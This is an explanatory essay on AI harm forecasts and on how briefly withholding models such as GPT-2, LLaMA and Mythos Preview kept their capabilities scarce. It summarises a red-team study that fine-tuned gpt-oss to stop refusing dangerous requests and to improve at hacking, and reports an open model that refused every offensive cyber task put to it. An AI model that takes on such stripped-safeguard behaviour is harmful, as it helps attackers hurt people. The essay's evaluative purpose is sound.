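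The bettor almost certainly won. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a Claude model released in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. Britain's AISI found that open models were catching up with older closed ones, but did not settle whether later open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the remaining gap at four to seven months. If the bettor won, the 99% forecast has a Brier score of about 0.0001.

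A test of ten runs is too small to justify such odds on its own. A model as good as Mythos Preview, with a true success rate of 30%, would complete fewer than three of the ten runs 38% of the time. The bettor could be that confident only because other evidence already indicated that GLM-5.2 was well behind.

The win was also little reassurance about open models. Less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in the exploit-building test by Fasano and colleagues.

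### A major attack within 6 to 12 months

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. According to the summary of the article in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), the companies thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access or even power and water. They expected it within 6 to 12 months, so the forecast expires in October 2027.

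Sean Lawson, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that people have made such forecasts about cyberattacks for thirty years without the catastrophe arriving. He traces the phrase to a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The think tank RAND later borrowed the phrase for its war games, and in a RAND scenario published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and by Lawson's account cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses. He supports planning for disasters, but thinks companies use these scenarios as marketing aimed at Congress.

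His history is a good reason to start from a low probability. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event next year as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of years in which it happened and n is the number of years observed. With no catastrophe in thirty years, that gives 1/32, or about 3%. But this estimate depends on next year resembling the last thirty, and the companies argue that AI has changed the conditions.

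The record of failed predictions that Lawson describes also depends on what counts as a prediction and what counts as one coming true. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, which was serious but not the national collapse imagined in the war games. Many of his examples were also exercises rather than predictions, so they weren't wrong just because the events they rehearsed didn't happen.

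The companies' forecast has the same problem with definitions. Within three weeks of the Axios report, during Black October, Binance stopped customer withdrawals after a suspected hack. That could count as a loss of access to financial services, unless the forecast requires a national banking failure. As Lawson summarizes it, the forecast has no threshold or probability. If "expected" means more than 50% and nothing happens by the deadline, the forecast will score worse than 0.25.

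FRI's experts appear to have been much less alarmed in the spring. Their median forecast was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, they thought it as likely to come after 2035 as before. That implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035, though medians don't combine exactly. Staff at AI companies have seen unreleased models that those experts had not, but the staff also have more to gain from Congress taking the threat seriously.

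The RAND Forecasting Initiative had already posed a better version of the question. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in any of 19 large countries before 1 July 2026. The rules required substantial use of AI, a credible link to a government and measurable disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. The question opened in December 2025, and 67 people made forecasts. The final crowd estimate was 4%, and the site resolved the question as "did not happen", which gives that estimate a Brier score of 0.04² = 0.0016.

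That score somewhat overstates the crowd's accuracy, because the 4% is the last estimate before the question closed, when there was hardly any time left for an attack. The December estimate would be a fairer test.

### The scores side by side

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake passes two million views in 2018, "yes" bettors | At least 50%, from the stakes | No | 0.25 or worse |
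| The same, "no" bettors | At most 50%, from the stakes | No | 0.25 or better |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test by the end of 2030 | At most 50%, from the median date | Yes | 0.25 or worse |
| State-linked AI cyberattack disrupts infrastructure before July 2026 | 4%, stated | No | 0.0016 |
| GLM-5.2 scores below Mythos Preview | About 99%, from the odds | Almost certainly yes | 0.0001 |

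Only the 4% is a stated probability. Averaging the rows would be meaningless, because different people answered questions of very different difficulty. Even the 4% could have been far too low, since a true chance of 20% would still have produced no such attack four times out of five. It would take about a hundred similar questions to tell whether such estimates were accurate. None of the scored forecasts was about the harm a particular withheld model would do if released.

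## How long withholding kept a capability scarce

If a predicted harm never appears, the warning may have been wrong, or withholding the model may have prevented it. Withholding can only prevent harm while nobody else offers an equivalent model, so the length of that period helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

The table below shows the number of months from a developer's announcement to the first comparable model that anyone could use online or download. A negative number means a comparable model was already available to the public when the developer announced its own. The table includes LLaMA, a language model that Meta tried to restrict to researchers.

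| Restricted model | Announced | First comparable model open to anyone | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest size | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | GPT-3 itself, without a waiting list, November 2021 | 18 at most |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, the same month | 0 |
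| LLaMA | February 2023 | LLaMA itself, leaked in March 2023 | Under 1 |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | −5 |
| Sora | February 2024 | Three rival generators, by the end of July 2024 | Under 6 |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | −14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, end of August 2026 | Under 5 |

Whether two models are comparable is a matter of judgement. For example, ElevenLabs asked for a one-minute recording, while VALL-E needed three seconds. GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview only at building exploits. A stricter standard for comparability would lengthen several of the gaps.

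Only GPT-3 stayed scarce for much longer than six months, probably because few organisations could afford to train or run a model of that size. People who wanted to run a model that good on their own computers waited up to 33 months, until LLaMA leaked. Meta reported that a version of LLaMA with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters beat it on most tests.

Withholding a model could have delayed a harm by roughly the length of each gap at most, compared with publishing the weights on the day of the announcement. The delay may have been shorter, since criminals also need time to adopt a new tool.

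### Two students copy GPT-2

In 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students in computer science at Brown University, with no experience building language models. In late August they published OpenGPT-2, a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI was still withholding, and let anyone download the weights.

OpenAI had described GPT-2 in a paper but had not released its training code or data. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain how they replaced both. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. Following OpenAI's description, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then extracted the English text and removed duplicates, very short pages and Wikipedia. They tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about missing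 details, without success. Their copy still predicted text about as well as the original on most of the test collections they tried.

Training the model took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, as Jeremy Howard had estimated in February. Google provided the computing for free through a research programme, so the price did not stop students from training it.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. Since so many others could also copy it, they thought publishing their version added little danger. They also thought it would help defenders, because language models were the best available tools for recognising machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures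 more than it slowed copying.

He had a point, although OpenAI had published samples from the full model in May so that researchers could train detectors. Those samples didn't show what the model would write after fine-tuning, which OpenAI found made detection harder.

The students were the first to publish a full-size copy of GPT-2, but Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had made his own version earlier, doing most of the work in April and May. Leahy (2019) estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that it took him 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, on top of free computing from Google. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but Solaiman and colleagues report that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. If he had gone ahead, the gap would have been less than five months.

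Several companies and institutes also held back. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face and the makers of Grover explicitly adopted a staged approach like its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. So the six-month gap depended on the restraint of many people who could have ended it sooner. OpenAI's example probably lengthened the gap, an effect of withholding that critics such as Anandkumar and Lipton did not consider.

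The students also published their training data, OpenWebText, which Facebook used to build another language model. In early 2023, OpenWebText was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face's site, with about 1.2 million downloads in February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Gokaslan said it was popular because OpenAI never released the original dataset.

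Copying a model also gets cheaper over time. By May 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). OpenAI had never withheld that size, but the larger ones have become cheaper to train too.

### LLaMA leaks in a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, who had to apply individually. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan to a copy on a file-sharing network. Hugging Face took down copies on its site at Meta's request, but by then the file was also circulating elsewhere.

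This kind of restriction is fragile because every approved researcher receives the model's full weights. If a company approves a thousand people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI did not face this problem with GPT-3 because its customers never received the weights.

Three months later, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They expected people to misuse LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, and complained that Meta seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, but LLaMA wrote it.

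The uses of LLaMA they could cite by then were much milder. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with matches. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot, Alpaca, on it, but took the demo offline shortly after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes the clearest later case of malicious use, the Russian network CopyCop's apparent switch to uncensored versions of Llama 3. Meta had trained Llama 3 separately and deliberately published its weights in April 2024, so CopyCop did not need the 2023 leak. The leak may have made Meta more willing to publish later models, but the company may already have been inclined to do so. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

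The senators correctly predicted the kind of harm and who would cause it, since spammers and fraudsters did use language models. We cannot tell whether they were right about its magnitude or its link to LLaMA, because Meta, like OpenAI with GPT-2, has no record of what people did with their copies of the model.

### Did open weights add to the harm?

The senators' example of the fake note shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but not that fraud would increase. Anyone can write such a note in a few minutes, and the senators mentioned that people had misused ChatGPT for phishing and malware despite its safeguards. Showing marginal harm would require evidence that fraudsters with LLaMA reached more victims or took more money than they could have without it.

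The six misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues found incomplete in February 2024 were also not enough to show added harm. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, and acknowledged that their test can't account for dangers nobody has thought of or show whether the benefits of an open release outweigh its risks.

CopyCop provides some of the missing evidence because researchers studied it before they reported its switch to Llama 3. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop was already publishing more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found that hardly anyone was sharing its new machine-written articles on social media that June.

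By September 2025 the network had many more sites and had begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, but Recorded Future judged that its methods had improved only marginally. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own false stories or appeared on social media. The others published rewritten news.

CopyCop did not need open weights to produce text in bulk. Open weights gave it independence from AI companies, which is a real advantage for a propagandist but probably added little to the harm. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the network also changed its sites and targets during the same period.

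For sexual images, the evidence of marginal harm is much stronger, as the contrast between Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 showed.

### A delay to run tests

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weights language model since GPT-2, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. Other companies had already published open models of similar ability, so a few weeks' delay could give OpenAI time to learn more before an irreversible release, but it could not keep the capability scarce.

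Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model as a skilled attacker might if he could not build such a model but could spend millions of dollars retraining it. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained it on expert material and web browsing for biology, and on 264 hacking puzzles for cybersecurity.

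They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, similar on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally somewhat better | Not compared |
| Main weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Failed every simulated network attack unless given hints |

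OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after this retraining, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues predicted that releasing it would add little risk.

Their study is unusually useful because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, rather than just the version OpenAI published. In biology, they retrained only their own model, which probably widened gpt-oss's lead over rival open models and made their conclusion harder to reach. In cybersecurity, they had no open models for comparison, so their conclusion relies on gpt-oss being weak. A more inventive attacker might also have got more out of it, since the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools. Test scores also don't measure harm, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

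They also pointed out a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk. If ten companies each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes the test, but the total increase may be large.

Something like this has since happened in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. By June, less than a year after gpt-oss was released, the open-weights GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of short hacking tasks. It also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

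The prediction about gpt-oss itself is harder to check, because OpenAI can't see what people do with the downloaded model.

### Four to seven months behind

The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

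AISI calculated the lag by finding the closed model that performed about as well as each open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

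A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and one seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

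GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits and arrived within AISI's range, even though the models in AISI's comparison were already on sale and Mythos Preview was not. Withholding Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have delayed an open equivalent by much, though one case can't settle this.

Withholding a model could in principle have slowed competitors' efforts to catch up by keeping its answers away from them. Competitors can train a new model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in this way for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

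AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Defenders still have better access, but each lead lasts only a few months.

### No second world to compare

The harms predicted for GPT-2 and Sora did not arrive on the predicted scale even after comparable models became public, so the delays are unlikely to have prevented them. Voice cloning had no period of scarcity, and it is too early to tell whether withholding Claude Mythos Preview prevented harm.

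DALL·E 2 is the strongest case for delay, since its restrictions seem to have held back some sexual images of real people for about four months. Even a delay that short matters to the people who would have been in the images. It would have helped more if legislators and schools had used the time to prepare, but there is little sign that they did.

None of these cases has a true control, in which the developer made the opposite choice and everything else stayed the same. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion come closest, but they also differed in their training data, and Stable Diffusion came out after people had already seen what DALL·E 2 could do. Comparing the months before and after a release doesn't isolate its effect either. LLaMA leaked three months after ChatGPT opened to the public and less than two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so if spam had risen that spring, nobody could have told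 which of them caused it.

The leak was still closer to an experiment than most releases, because Meta did not choose its timing after judging the risk. Researchers could have learned more from it if someone had already been measuring machine-written spam and fraud.

Developers could also run partial experiments. When OpenAI was admitting up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2, it could have picked them at random from the waiting list, then compared how many of them posted abusive pictures anywhere online with how many of those still waiting did. That would have measured how much access changes users' behavior. It would have missed any harm that spreads beyond the users, such as a general loss of trust in photographs, because people on the waiting list would have been exposed to it too.
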